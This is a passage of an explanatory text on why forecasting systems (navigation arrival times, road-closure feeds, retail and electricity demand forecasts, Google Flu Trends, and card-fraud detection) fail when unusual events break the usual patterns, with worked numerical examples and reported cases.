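Live speeds predict the next few minutes better than the averages do, but the averages are better an hour ahead. The model combines the two and is more accurate than either. A version without information about how the segments connect was almost as accurate, with errors of 40.7 and 50.1 seconds.

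The engineers trained the models in this comparison on data from January 2020, before the Covid-19 pandemic had changed traffic in Los Angeles. They ran a later test on the live service during the pandemic, but tried to pick cities where it had disturbed traffic least, to measure performance in regular conditions. The results are therefore of little use for judging how the models perform when something unusual happens.

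### One bad evening in 17 weeks

Suppose a stretch of road normally takes 10 minutes at 18:00 on a Thursday, and once in the past 17 weeks a concert doubled that to 20. The average becomes

(16 × 10 + 1 × 20) / 17 ≈ 10.6 minutes

The concert has raised the average by about 6%, so if there is another one this Thursday, the estimate from historical data will be 10.6 minutes for a drive that takes 20. If this week's event is the first of its kind, the estimate will be 10 minutes.

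The 17-week average predicts annual events no better than first-time events, because last year's marathon was 52 weeks ago and falls outside the window. For events that recur irregularly, the average can be too high or too low. If a football team played at home on six of the past 17 Saturdays and each match doubled the travel time from 10 to 20 minutes, the average is about 13.5 minutes. This is 3.5 minutes too long when the team is away and 6.5 minutes too short when it is at home. A list of fixtures would separate the two kinds of Saturday, but the inputs that Derrow-Pinion and colleagues list include no fixtures, calendars or closure notices.

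Live speeds correct the estimate once traffic slows. This is enough for a driver two minutes from the stadium, but not for one who sets off at 16:00 and will pass it at 17:00, just as the crowd comes out, because the live data at 16:00 show roads that are still clear.

The engineers' training method may also have made the model less sensitive to rare disruptions. It penalises errors by their square up to 400 seconds, but beyond that the penalty grows only in proportion to the error. This stops a few extreme trips from dominating the result, which is sensible for everyday accuracy. But when a two-kilometre stretch takes seven minutes longer than predicted, the cause is quite likely a crash, a closure or a crowd.

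Google has said that its estimates are accurate for over 97% of trips. As with the bakery's forecasts, that share can be high even if the estimates fail on the rare days with a closure or a big event.

Google has since extended the approach to carpool lanes, which are open only to cars with several occupants. Google Research's *How we created HOV-specific ETAs in Google Maps* describes how the company produces separate estimates for these lanes. It infers which past trips used them and trains the model on those trips' travel times. A new carpool lane has no past trips, so its first estimates must come from another source.

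### How a closure gets into the app

Google Maps uses more information than its arrival-time model does. The app also uses local government data and incident reports from drivers, according to BGR's *How Google Maps Predicts Traffic Slowdowns Before They Happen*. A closure can therefore change the route before the model estimates an arrival time.

Many closures start as an entry in a road agency's own mapping software. Mitchell's *Esri Opens Community Maps Road Closure Sharing to Google Maps And Waze* describes a connection that lets agencies using Esri's ArcGIS send these entries to both apps through Waze for Cities, Google-owned Waze's data-sharing programme. More than 100 communities contribute closures through Esri's scheme. An entry usually includes the location and expected duration, and often the cause or a suggested detour.

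The Work Zone Data Exchange gives US road agencies a common format for describing roadworks. The US Department of Transportation started it so that apps and car makers would not have to interpret a different format for every state. Each record gives the location, the start and end times and the effect on traffic, with separate codes for closing all lanes and closing only some.

Tammia, Kämä and Peltonen (2025) describe Digitraffic, Finland's national road data service, in *Adopting Road-Weather Open Data in Route Recommendation Engine*. The service's traffic messages cover accidents, roadworks and temporary weight limits, and include an estimated duration and a description in ordinary language. The researchers point out that a router that uses such alerts can avoid a disruption before congestion forms. They also found that the data need heavy cleaning and formatting before a route planner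 can use them.

After a closure notice reaches the app, the app still has to apply it to the right direction of travel, and the router has to compare the closure's start time with the driver's expected arrival time. In the bridge example, a router that used the time of the request instead would treat the bridge as open. The city also has to correct the notice if the work starts late or finishes early.

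### When the warning does not get through

A map can stay wrong even when the people responsible for a road know that cars can't use it. *Apple and Google received panicked letters from a Scottish council* (Hogg, 2024) reports that the council had to write to the two companies because their directions kept sending vehicles down a flight of steps. The council had no dependable way to get the correction onto the map.

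A mistake like this is more dangerous far from help. In early 2024, two German tourists in Australia followed Google Maps onto a closed dirt road, where their car got stuck. They were stranded for a week, according to the OECD's *Google Maps Error Strands Tourists in Australian Wilderness for a Week* (2024), and Google apologised. In November 2023, the app had offered drivers returning from Las Vegas a short cut that turned out to be a dirt track through the Mojave Desert. *Google Maps les envoie en plein désert, 5 000 dollars de dégâts* (Pujol, 2026) recounts that Google apologised for that too, but that an Arizona sheriff issued another warning about the app in the summer of 2026. Here the app lacked information about the road surface, which anyone who had driven the track could have supplied.

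In September 2022, Philip Paxson drove off a collapsed bridge at night in Hickory, North Carolina, and died. The bridge had been down for nine years, and state troopers found no barriers or warning signs. Paxson's family sued Google and several property companies in September 2023. The complaint, as the Associated Press reported it, alleges that a local resident reported the collapse through Google Maps' "suggest an edit" function in 2020 and received an email saying that Google was reviewing the report, but that the app still directed Paxson across the bridge two years later.

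Telemetry could have suggested that the bridge was out, because nobody can have driven across it since it fell. A day without a crossing means little on a quiet road, but several years without one is strong evidence that the road no longer goes through. A router that assumes a default speed when it has no readings treats such a road as merely quiet.

### Fires and power cuts

Emergencies can make live traffic speeds misleading. In December 2017, a wildfire reached the Bel-Air district of Los Angeles, and police asked drivers to avoid navigation apps. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that the apps were steering people onto open streets in burning neighbourhoods. The streets were clear because residents had left and other drivers were staying away. A router that looks for the fastest road will favour such streets, since phone speeds show only how freely traffic is moving. The police and fire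 service knew where the fire was, but that information had evidently not reached the apps in time to change the routes.

A power cut on 20 December 2025 disabled traffic signals across much of San Francisco. Driverless taxis from Waymo, a sister company of Google, stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service that evening. Waymo explained a few days later that its cars treat an unlit signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote employee. By its account, the cars crossed more than 7,000 unlit signals that day, and the volume of requests created a backlog that left some cars waiting in the road for an answer.

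A procedure that works for one broken signal can fail when hundreds go out together. Suppose remote staff can answer ten requests a minute and normally receive two. If 30 a minute come in for a quarter of an hour, 300 cars will be waiting by the end, and the last will wait half an hour. Each car had detected its own unlit signal correctly. The electricity company and most residents knew that the power was out over a wide area, but the cars did not have that information.

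Waymo said it was updating its cars with details of power cuts so that they could cross unlit junctions more decisively, and that it was revising its emergency procedures. The diagnosis that the cars lacked this information is Waymo's own, and the next large power cut will be a better test of it.

### When the warning is wrong

Closure notices help only if they are accurate. In September 2026, Google Maps showed the A9, a main road through the Scottish Highlands, as closed when it was open. DeCourville (2026) reports in *Google Maps Glitch Wreaks Havoc In Scotland* that the app sent drivers along a single-lane road through the villages of Guay, Tulliemet and Ballinluig. Traffic from both directions filled the lane, and some drivers had to reverse to get out. Google said it had fixed the error, but users still reported problems days later. Loupia (2026) reports in *À cause d'un bug, Google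 Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes* that some residents could not leave their homes.

A similar error had occurred on 29 May 2025, at the start of a holiday, when Google Maps showed motorways across Germany as closed. Engadget's *Google Maps falsely told drivers in Germany that roads across the country* reports that drivers looking for other routes caused jams and that some people called the police to ask what was going on. The false closures disappeared by early evening, according to Brussels Signal's *If Germans invaded Belgium again would they use Google Maps* (2025). Google did not give a cause, but said its traffic information came from outside data providers, public transport authorities and user reports.

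On 10 March 2026, Google Maps wrongly showed part of the A3 motorway near Wiesbaden as closed for more than half a day. In the City of Wiesbaden's *False Report Circulated for Hours*, the city's head of transport complained that Google should correct such errors "within minutes, not hours", because the diverted cars had clogged the city at rush hour. In Italy, the app reported the A22 Brenner motorway closed when roadworks had only narrowed it, according to 9colonne's *Phantom closure on the Brenner highway yet another Google Maps error*. Separate codes for narrowed and closed roads should make this mistake less likely.

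A second source of information could have exposed these errors. GovTech notes that German drivers who opened Apple Maps or Waze would have found the motorways open. Google's own telemetry may also have contradicted the notices, since plenty of cars must have stayed on the A9, and phones moving along a road at normal speed are good evidence that it is open. A simple check could alert an employee when hundreds of phones are still moving along a road marked "closed". It would work best on busy roads, and it couldn't test notices of future closures. It might also wrongly flag a closure that has just begun, for the few minutes it takes the last cars to clear the road.

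Live speed data can also be false. DeCourville recalls that in February 2020 a German artist used 99 phones to trick Google Maps into showing a traffic jam. So when a notice and the live speed data disagree, neither should automatically take priority.

A correct hazard report becomes wrong if it stays on the map after the hazard is gone. Google Maps users can report crashes, roadworks or objects on the road, and the app then asks other users whether the hazard is still there. If nobody confirms it, the report normally expires. *Google Maps is flooded with incident reports that won't go away* (McNeal, 2026) describes how reports in parts of the American Midwest stayed on the map for hours or even days in October 2026. Chicago was affected, and McNeal also noticed many reports around Indianapolis and Minneapolis.

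Choosing an expiry time is hard because a lack of confirmations is ambiguous. Half an hour without one on a busy motorway suggests that somebody has cleared the crash, but on a mountain road at night it may only mean that nobody has driven past. An expiry rule should therefore depend on how many users have passed the spot since the report, as well as on how much time has passed. How cautious the rule should be depends on how much harm a false warning does compared with a missed one.

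### Forecasting a crowd

A crowd is harder to forecast than a closure, because the app has to estimate how many people will come, when they will leave and which roads they will take. Planned events raise traffic by 10% to 50%, depending on the size of the event, the venue and the surrounding roads, according to earlier findings cited by Tian, Cai and colleagues (2026) in *Monitoring Urban Traffic Dynamics at High Spatiotemporal Resolution Using Distributed Acoustic Sensing*.

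Tian and colleagues measured traffic in College Station, Texas, in October and November 2023, using the vibrations that vehicles cause in a buried fibre-optic cable. Home football games produced several surges as people arrived and left, with congestion concentrated in certain places. Thanksgiving reduced traffic throughout the holiday and flattened the usual daily peaks. Both are on the calendar, but a model that labelled them only as "special days" would have to make the same adjustment for opposite effects.

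Live data can help with part of the problem. Tammia and colleagues note that concerts and sports events often cause a wave of congestion before they start and another when they end. They cite work that predicts the second wave from the size of the first and the record of similar events. This method can react to an unexpectedly large audience, but it still requires information that an event is taking place and roughly when it will end. Without that information, the first wave looks like ordinary congestion that has cleared.

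*SeMob* (Chen, Jiang and Huang, 2025) measured what event information adds to traffic forecasts, using 911 scheduled events held at large Californian venues over one year. Before the day of each event, language-model programs took its time, place and nature from venue calendars, searched the preceding month's posts on X for signs of public interest, and wrote a description of the likely effect on traffic. A forecasting model then used this text and the previous hour's road-sensor counts to predict the next hour of traffic.

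The model with event information had an average error of 25.1, compared with 29.1 for the best of nine models without it. These figures cover sensors within three kilometres of the venue, from two hours before each event to two hours after it. The 13.9% reduction was the largest in the study. With windows that extended four hours either side, the reduction was about 7%. Chen and colleagues report that the model's advantage was largest near the venue and close to the time of the event.

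Some of the gain may not come from the text. The nine other models learned from the whole road network on all kinds of days, whereas SeMob's forecasting model also trained specifically on periods around events. When Chen and colleagues removed parts of their system, the error rose by less than the gain. For example, skipping the step that analyses the collected text for its likely effect on traffic raised the error from 25.1 to 26.5.

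The result is still useful because every model in the comparison had the previous hour of live traffic, so event information evidently helps even when the crowd is starting to appear in the data. It could help more when a driver plans a trip the day before, but Chen and colleagues did not test that. They say the method suits large planned events with plenty of text about them but does not apply directly to emergencies, which usually come without advance text. Other ways of adding known events to a forecast work for sales and electricity as well as for roads.

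### Advice that changes the traffic

A weather forecast does not change the weather, but directions from a popular navigation app can change the traffic. Suppose 1,200 cars an hour travel between two towns, and there are two roads:

main road: 10 + (cars / 100) minutes

side road: 10 + (cars / 20) minutes

If everyone takes the main road, the journey takes 22 minutes, while the empty side road would take 10. An app that uses only current travel times recommends the side road. This is good advice for one driver, but if 600 drivers follow it, the side road takes 40 minutes and the main road 16. The app then recommends the main road, and the traffic may swing back. Both roads take 20 minutes when only 200 cars use the side road, but the app has to predict the effect of its own advice to find that split.

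Machine-learning researchers call a prediction performative if it affects its own outcome. A navigation app can make its own prediction false by sending so many drivers to an empty road that it fills up. If the app warns of a jam at 17:00 and enough drivers avoid the road, the jam never forms, and a useful warning looks like a false alarm in the records. An engineer who retrained the model on those records without correcting for the warning's effect would train it not to predict such jams.

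Google has measured the effect of its routing advice on real traffic. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes a six-month experiment in ten large US cities. In each city, the researchers chose about 100 regularly congested road segments. They made the routing software penalize those segments, so that it preferred alternatives with similar travel times on similar types of road. The software applied the penalties throughout a city one day and used its normal settings the next.

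This alternation lets the researchers compare whole days, which includes the effects of rerouting on other drivers, among them people who don't use the app. If they had rerouted randomly chosen drivers and compared them with others on the same day, both groups would have shared the same roads. A car that leaves a congested motorway makes it slightly faster for those who stay, so the comparison group would have benefited too.

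The experiment changed the recommended route for fewer than 2% of observed trips. Speeds on the chosen segments rose by about 2%, and fuel consumption there fell by 0.5% to 1%. Across all the affected roads, including those that received the extra cars, speeds rose by about 0.35%, or 0.5% in the morning and afternoon peaks. These gains are small, but they came from small changes, and the diverted traffic did not cancel them out.

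In the experiment, small numbers of cars moved to roads that could take them. A closure, real or mistaken, diverts far more traffic at once and may leave only one alternative. Traffic had probably flowed freely on the single-lane road beside the A9, because the road had never carried a main road's traffic before that weekend. Even if the closure had been real, an app that judged the detour by its past speeds would have sent too many drivers through the villages.

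## What happens to demand forecasts when the pattern breaks?

A routing system can send a driver a new route within seconds. Shops and electricity operators are less able to correct their mistakes, because they must commit to a quantity before they know the demand. A supermarket orders tomorrow's bread today, and a grid operator needs power stations ready before people switch on their kettles.

### Groceries in spring 2020

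When Covid-19 spread, almost no retailer had sales data from an earlier pandemic. Heaven (2020) reported in *Our weird behavior during the pandemic is messing with AI models*, an article for MIT Technology Review, that products related to the virus took less than a week to fill Amazon's top ten searches in several countries at the end of February 2020. They replaced phone cases, chargers and Lego. In India, bulk orders disrupted the automated stock system of a company that supplied sauces to shops, because nobody had trained it on such a spike.

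Zuokas, Gul and Lim (2022), in *How did COVID-19 change what people buy*, measured the size of the errors at a Dutch supermarket chain with over 20% of the national market. They sorted its sales into 150 product categories. For each category, they fitted four standard forecasting models to sales from before the pandemic, averaged the four forecasts, and compared the result with what customers bought:

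excess = (actual sales − forecast) / forecast

| Products | Period | Sales compared with forecast |
|---|---|---|
| All | 11–24 March 2020 | 30.6% above |
| Hand soap | 11–24 March 2020 | about 9.2 times the usual |
| Toilet paper, pasta, rice, tinned food | 11–24 March 2020 | more than 100% above |
| Snack bars | April 2020 | 30% below |
| All | rest of the pandemic period | 5.4% above |
| Hand soap | rest of the pandemic period | 83.3% above |

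In a test on the year before the pandemic, the typical forecast error was 1.5% for cat food and 6.6% for breakfast cereal. The average increase in demand across the whole shop, 30.6%, greatly understates the problem because demand rose unevenly. The shop could have managed, with difficulty, a 30.6% increase for every product, but soap sells out on the first morning when demand is nine times the usual level.

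Zuokas and colleagues made these forecasts afterwards, so the figures don't measure the errors of the chain's own software, which would have received new sales data as the weeks passed. The errors in forecasting demand were probably larger than the table shows, because sales stop when stock runs out. If 900 customers want a pack of soap and the shop has 100, the till records 100 sales. Adulyasak, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Retail Analytics in the New Normal*, call such records censored and suggest estimating the missing demand from how fast a product sold before it ran out.

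British households behaved similarly. *Preparing for a pandemic* compares purchases in 138 categories over the four weeks before the lockdown of 23 March with the same weeks of 2019. Soap purchases more than doubled, and purchases in 30 categories rose by more than a quarter.

Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, uses a model to predict whether a product will be on the shelf when a shopper arrives. From mid-March, the company's measure of the model's accuracy fell from 93% to 61% (Vanian, 2020, *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic*). Engineers had been training the model on several weeks of shopper reports. They cut this to ten days at most and updated the predictions every hour instead of every three hours. By June, the measure had risen to about 85%.

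Retraining takes time, because the model needs enough new reports to learn from. Instacart describes a quicker remedy, which is to change the cut-off that decides which products customers can order. Suppose the model gives toilet paper a 70% chance of being in stock, and the app offers anything above 60%. If staff know that the model now overestimates availability, they can raise the cut-off to 80%, and the app will stop offering toilet paper while the model is being retrained. Customers then see fewer products but have fewer orders cancelled.

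Forecasts across the industry got worse, but they were not useless. Inside Logistics' *Pandemic puts paid to demand planning* reports on a benchmark study of consumer goods worth more than $200 billion, in which demand planning errors rose by 20% and extreme errors by 33%.

Electricity forecasters recovered faster. *Quantitative Assessment of U.S. Bulk Power Systems and Market Operations during COVID-19* (2021) compares the errors of American day-ahead forecasts in 2020 with those of 2019. In most markets the errors were larger before May and then shrank, and the forecasts for July 2020 were more accurate than those for July 2019. Offices and restaurants stayed shut for weeks, and day-ahead forecasters get new readings every day, so the new pattern soon dominated the recent data. The readings also kept coming, whereas a shop that runs out of soap has no more soap sales to record. A reactive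 system could therefore handle this first occurrence after a few weeks of larger errors.

### When the abnormal months become training data

Retailers faced a second problem after the panic passed. Their records now included the panic, and a model trained on those records could treat it as part of the normal pattern.

Suppose a shop sold 100 packs of soap in a normal week of March 2019 and 920 in the same week of 2020. A program that averages the same week of the past two years will forecast 510 for March 2021. If demand has settled at 183 packs, the shop will order nearly three times what it needs. If the shop deletes 2020 from the records, the forecast drops to 100 and the shop runs out.

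A much shorter interruption can also make forecasts less accurate. In *Resilient Neural Forecasting Systems*, Amazon researchers Bohlke-Schneider, Kapoor and Januschowski (2020) describe a model that forecasts warehouse attendance at the company, which is the share of scheduled hours that staff work. One warehouse closed for a week, and the records showed zero attendance. In this example, the model's average error was 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1 with those zeros left in the data, and 0.04 with the week marked as missing.

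Bohlke-Schneider and colleagues' software finds anomalous weeks by comparing each new figure with the previous week's forecast. If the gap exceeds a set threshold, the software discards the figure and treats it as missing. But a lasting change also begins with a large gap, and the model could never learn from it if the software kept discarding the new figures. The researchers therefore assume that an anomaly is a lasting change if it goes on too long, and staff have to flag these long anomalies by hand. This is little work when a storm closes one building, but in 2020 every warehouse and shop had a long anomaly at once.

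Fildes, Kolassa and Ma (2022), in *Post-script*, a review of retail forecasting after the pandemic began, separate the abnormal records into three groups:

- Some records say nothing about future demand, such as zero sales in a closed shop or from an empty shelf.
- Others are accurate but unlikely to recur, such as the huge response to discounts on olive oil when people feared shortages.
- The rest may mark a lasting change, such as higher demand for hand sanitiser.

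A forecaster can mark the first group as missing. For the second, Fildes and colleagues suggest adding a variable that equals 1 in the panic weeks and 0 otherwise. The model then attributes the extra sales to that variable, and the forecaster sets it to 0 for future weeks. For the third group, the forecaster leaves the variable at 1.

Adulyasak and colleagues recommend dividing the records into those from before the pandemic, the panic weeks and the steadier period that followed, then trying different mixtures of the three until the forecasts are good enough. They advise keeping the older records because much of people's behavior had not changed. For example, customers who bought hot dogs still bought buns.

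None of these methods reveals which group a record belongs to. The sales figures for April 2020 would have been the same whether customers kept washing their hands more often or stopped within a month. Some evidence came when the Dutch government relaxed its restrictions between the first and second waves. Zuokas and colleagues found that total sales then fell to 1.5% above forecast, but sales of cooking and baking ingredients stayed well above it. They took this as a sign that people would go on cooking more at home, though a few summer weeks are weak evidence of a lasting habit. Bohlke-Schneider and colleagues wrote during the first wave that experts outperform automated systems in such conditions. Fildes and colleagues agree that planners' judgement had to replace many model forecasts, but warn that abandoning all the models too early would be dangerous.

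### Surges after television broadcasts

Electricity operators have to match supply to demand second by second. When demand rises faster than supply, the frequency of the current falls below its normal value, which is 50 hertz in Europe, and a large enough fall can cause a blackout. Automatic controls correct small deviations, but a large, sudden rise in demand requires power stations that are ready to start.

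In Britain, television causes some of the sharpest rises in electricity demand. Millions of people watch a football match, and at half-time many of them open the fridge and put the kettle on. When England beat Germany in the European Championship in June 2021, demand rose by about 1 gigawatt (GW) at half-time and 1.6 GW after the final whistle, according to NESO, the company that now operates Britain's electricity system. The 1.6 GW rise is equivalent to about 888,000 kettles.

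A forecast that continued the last half-hour's demand would have missed the entire 1.6 GW, because viewers were sitting down during the second half. A forecast copied from the previous evening, when there was no England match, would have missed it too.

NESO's forecasters start from the television schedule and data on earlier surges. England's win over Colombia in 2018 produced a surge of 1.4 GW. Reusing that figure for the Germany match would have given a forecast 0.2 GW too low, but it is easier to pick the closest earlier match in hindsight. If the forecasters had instead reused the record of 2.8 GW, from the 1990 World Cup semi-final, they would have been 1.2 GW too high.

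Forecasters need to choose a suitable past match for comparison, and older records gradually become less useful. National Grid ESO's *It's coming ohm* explains that streaming and on-demand viewing have spread out the moments when people leave their screens. The company, NESO's predecessor, forecast a surge of up to 2 GW for the final of the 2021 tournament, about 0.6 GW more than at half-time in the semi-final. Before the 2026 World Cup, NESO (2026) expected a surge of up to 0.8 GW for England's match against Croatia, but up to 0.2 GW for Scotland's late-night matches.

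The schedule doesn't fix the exact minute, because a match can run into extra time and penalties, so engineers watch the broadcast. Energy Saving Trust describes a BBC documentary scene in which a control room engineer follows the soap opera *EastEnders* and brings in more power as soon as the credits appear. Pumped-storage hydroelectric stations are useful here because they hold water in a high reservoir and can release it through turbines at short notice. Engineers use the forecast to have these stations ready and watch the live broadcast to decide when to use them.

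Events other than television broadcasts can also cause surges in electricity demand. During the lockdowns of 2020, people across Britain stood outside on Thursdays at 20:00 to applaud health workers. One evening, NESO recorded a rise of 0.8 GW when they went back indoors. The operator knew when the first applause was scheduled but had no record of how such an event affected demand. By the second or third week, a program with no information about the applause could have forecast a surge from demand on previous Thursdays.

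### The eclipse of 12 August 2026

An eclipse affects the supply of electricity rather than the demand. Solar panels provided about 13% of the European Union's electricity in 2025, and a solar eclipse was due on 12 August 2026 while many of them were still producing. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, forecast a loss of up to 9.7 GW between 19:15 and 21:30 Central European Summer Time if skies were clear, in *Transmission system operators prepare for solar eclipse to ensure secure system operation* (2026).

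A program that copied the previous evening's solar output would have overestimated the supply by that amount. Extrapolating from the first minutes of an eclipse can be even worse. pv magazine's *Meteocontrol solar eclipse analysis reveals German grid durability* (2015) reports that German solar output fell from 13 GW to 5 GW in 45 minutes during the eclipse of March 2015. Continuing that fall for another 45 minutes gives minus 3 GW, which is impossible. After the eclipse, output rose to 20 GW, more than before it, because the Sun was higher by then.

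The operators knew from astronomers when the 2026 eclipse would happen, so they briefed control-room staff, told electricity traders how much solar power to expect, ordered extra solar forecasts from weather services and avoided taking power lines out of service during the eclipse.

The size of the loss of solar output was less certain than its timing. Clouds reduce the loss, since a panel already in shade has less output to lose. Spain stood to lose up to 5 GW, or about 13% of peak demand on a typical August Wednesday, according to Edison Group's *Why the solar eclipse is now an energy story* (2026). For Britain, NESO's central estimate was 0.7 GW, but calculations from historical data gave up to 1.3 GW. Part of the difficulty is that the operator has no readings from Britain's many rooftop panels. When their output falls, the households draw more from the grid, which the operator sees as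 a jump in demand. Readings from those panels would have narrowed the range.

During an earlier eclipse, on 10 June 2021, solar output in continental Europe fell by at most 4.9 GW. Red Eléctrica (2021), Spain's grid operator, described this as in line with the operators' forecast, and the grid frequency stayed close to 50 hertz.

### Data centres waiting for a connection

American grid operators also have to forecast demand several years ahead, because power stations and transmission lines take that long to build. Developers have asked to connect data centres that will use as much electricity as a city, but this shift in demand doesn't appear in the load data because the data centres haven't been built yet.

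PJM, which operates the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states and Washington, D.C., set its record for peak demand in 2006, at about 166 GW. That record still stood at the end of 2025. Extrapolating from nearly two decades of peaks would give a flat line. PJM's January 2022 forecast was nearly flat, with the summer peak growing by 0.4% a year over the next decade. PJM raised the rate to 3.1% in its January 2025 forecast and to 3.6% in January 2026. At 3.6% a year, the peak would grow from about 156 GW in 2026 to about 222 GW in 2036. At 0.4%, it would reach only about 162 GW. PJM attributes nearly all the growth it expects up to 2030 to data centres.

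The 60 GW difference comes mostly from plans that utilities have reported to PJM, and these can overstate future demand. A developer may ask several utilities about the same project to see which can connect it first, then build it in only one place. Other developers fail to find money, land or chips. Those who do build often ask for more power than they use, to leave room for growth.

Suppose a utility has ten requests for 0.5 GW each. Three are duplicate requests for projects that will be built elsewhere, two are for projects that never get funding, and the other five are for projects that will draw half the power requested. Counting every request gives 5 GW of new demand, extrapolating past load gives zero, and the true figure is 1.25 GW.

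ERCOT, which operates most of Texas's grid, has published demand forecasts with and without a correction for projects that may open late or use less power than requested. Its record peak was 85.5 GW, in August 2023. Its 2025 forecast for 2031 reached 218 GW when it included all the demand that utilities had reported, some of it without signed contracts. ERCOT then found that existing data centres were drawing about half the power they had requested. It scaled down the demand from new projects and assumed later opening dates, which lowered the forecast to 145 GW.

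The gap between the two forecasts, 73 GW, is nearly as large as the record peak. Nobody can calculate the error of either until 2031. The correction assumes that future data centres will resemble earlier ones, many of which were much smaller than those now planned. PJM has also started to examine projects more strictly, which was one reason its 2026 forecast for the next few years was slightly lower than the previous one.

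A forecast that is too low may leave the grid short of power when the data centres open, and one that is too high can leave households paying for power stations and lines that nobody needs. A 2025 Texas law is meant to improve the information behind forecasts. It requires developers of very large sites to pay for a study of their grid connection and to disclose whether they have made a similar request elsewhere in the state. The fee discourages speculative requests, and the disclosure makes it easier to count each project once.

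### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends had plenty of data, and the data arrived quickly. It is the best-known example of a system that failed anyway.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collect reports from doctors on the share of visits by patients with flu-like symptoms. The figures appear one to two weeks late. In 2008, Google began to estimate the same share from internet searches, with a delay of about a day. Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues explained the method in the journal *Nature* in 2009. They compared 50 million common search terms with several years of CDC figures and kept the 45 that together gave the best fit. A simple equation then turned the frequency of those searches into an estimate:

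log-odds(share of visits) = a + b × log-odds(share of searches)

The log-odds of a share p is log(p / (1 − p)), and a and b are constants the researchers fitted to past data.

The first failure came within months, in spring 2009, when a new type of flu, H1N1 (swine flu), spread outside the normal season and Google's estimates were too low. Cook, Conrad and colleagues from Google and the CDC later found that the correlation between the estimates and the CDC's figures dropped to 0.29 during this first wave, where 1 would be a perfect match. That autumn, Google replaced the model with one that used data from the new outbreak.

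The revised model then erred in the other direction. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) found that the model's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011. At one point in the winter of 2012–13, Google's figure was more than double the CDC's.

Lazer and colleagues give two main explanations. The first is that Google compared 50 million search terms with only 1,152 data points. With so many candidates, some terms will match by coincidence, and others will match because they are also popular in winter. Google's researchers removed searches about high-school basketball for this reason, but they could not be sure they had caught every such term. Lazer and colleagues call the original model "part flu detector, part winter detector", which would explain why it missed an outbreak that began in spring.

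The second explanation is that Google kept changing its search engine. In 2011 it started suggesting related searches, and in 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. Both changes could lead healthy or mildly ill people to search more about flu. This is concept drift, and Google, which ran the model, had probably caused some of it. Lazer and colleagues could not confirm how much, because Google had not published the search terms.

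A much simpler method than Google Flu Trends estimated the current level of flu from CDC figures that were already two weeks old. Its average error was 0.31 percentage points, compared with 0.49 for Google Flu Trends. Combining the two methods reduced the error to 0.23. The searches therefore contained useful information, but Google would have done better to correct its estimates with the slower official figures. Google stopped publishing its estimates in 2015.

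Google Flu Trends was an attempt to measure the present, although people often describe it as a failed prediction. It used each week's searches to estimate that week's illness, which researchers call nowcasting. If it had worked perfectly, a pharmacist would have known on Monday how many people had been ill the previous week, well before the CDC published its figure. She would still have had to forecast how much medicine to order for next month. Faster measurement shortens the detection delay, which helps with an outbreak that has already started, but it does not show when the next one will come.

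### Would better data have been enough?

One view of such failures is that the software was sound but lacked the right data. The eclipse fits this view well. An engineer who knows when the eclipse will happen can calculate how much sunlight will reach the panels, and the relation between sunlight and output is well known. The data the operator needs are the eclipse timetable, a weather forecast and a list of panels.

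The grocery forecasts of 2020 are a harder case. The obvious candidate for a better feed is a list of lockdown dates. Suppose a retailer had added one to its model:

sales = normal sales + effect × lockdown

Here lockdown equals 1 during a lockdown and 0 at all other times. It was 0 in every week on record before 2020, so the effect was always multiplied by zero. An effect of 800 packs of soap therefore fits those records exactly as well as no effect. The variable would have given the model the date of the lockdown, but the model could not have estimated the size of the effect from its own history.

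In Britain, the lockdown date would also have come too late to help. *The impact of COVID-19 on the UK fresh food supply chain* (2020) found that sales of canned vegetables peaked in the week ending 22 March, at 113% above their 2019 value. The government announced the lockdown on 23 March. Volumes had already risen by 15% to 30% each week for four weeks. A program that reacted to this rise would have done better than one that waited for the announcement.

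Adulyasak and colleagues recommend such early detection, with close monitoring of the shops and products where panic buying tends to start. A retailer that notices it in time can limit how many packs each customer may buy, and can benefit from the limit without knowing how long the panic will last. The researchers cite a study in which software for making these decisions could give customers about 57% more access to essential products during panic buying.

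Internet searches for toilet paper and hand sanitiser also surged in March 2020. They indicated what customers wanted even where the shelves were empty, but they gave little advance notice because they surged during the panic buying. Fildes and colleagues are sceptical about search data more generally. They cite a critical review of its value for sales forecasting and say they have since seen no convincing evidence to contradict that review.

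Foreign data might have given more warning. Heaven reports that Amazon searches for pandemic products peaked first in Italy, then in Spain, France, Canada and the United States, with Britain and Germany slightly behind. A British supermarket with Italian sales figures could have estimated which products would run out. But it would have had to judge that British customers would soon behave like Italian ones, and British sales records could not have confirmed this in February.

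For data centres, more data can make the forecast worse. A utility that adds up every request will get a higher total than one that misses half of them, and the higher total may be less accurate. The utility can improve its forecast by learning which requests are duplicates and how much power similar sites use. But some of the missing information does not exist yet, because the developers have not decided what to build.

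## Why do fraud detectors learn of new behaviour late?

A bank knows the amount, time and shop of a card payment immediately, but if it approves the payment, it may take months to learn whether the cardholder made it. If it blocks the payment, it may never learn. A fraud detector therefore classifies new payments using labels ("fraudulent" or "honest") from much older ones.

### The life of one card payment

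Suppose a thief uses a copied card number to buy $180 headphones online on 1 March. The bank's software compares the payment with the card's history and gives it a score, an estimate of the probability of fraud. According to *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022), the real-time part of a typical system has a tenth of a second to do this.

The software then approves the payment, blocks it or asks for more proof, such as a code sent to the customer's phone. If it blocks the payment, the bank may never learn whether it was fraudulent. An honest customer might phone to complain, while a thief would just try another card, so silence suggests fraud without proving it. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021), a research agenda from the travel company Booking.com, points out that a company can only suspect that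 such payments were fraudulent, so it can't count them as labelled.

In this case the score is low and the software approves the payment. A slower program may then re-examine the payment using more of the card's history and send the most suspicious cases to investigators, who block the card if they confirm fraud. An alert can wait from a few minutes to several days for an investigator, and *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* proposes using the purchases made during that wait. If three more electronics purchases follow the headphones while the alert is in the queue, the software has better evidence than it did at first.

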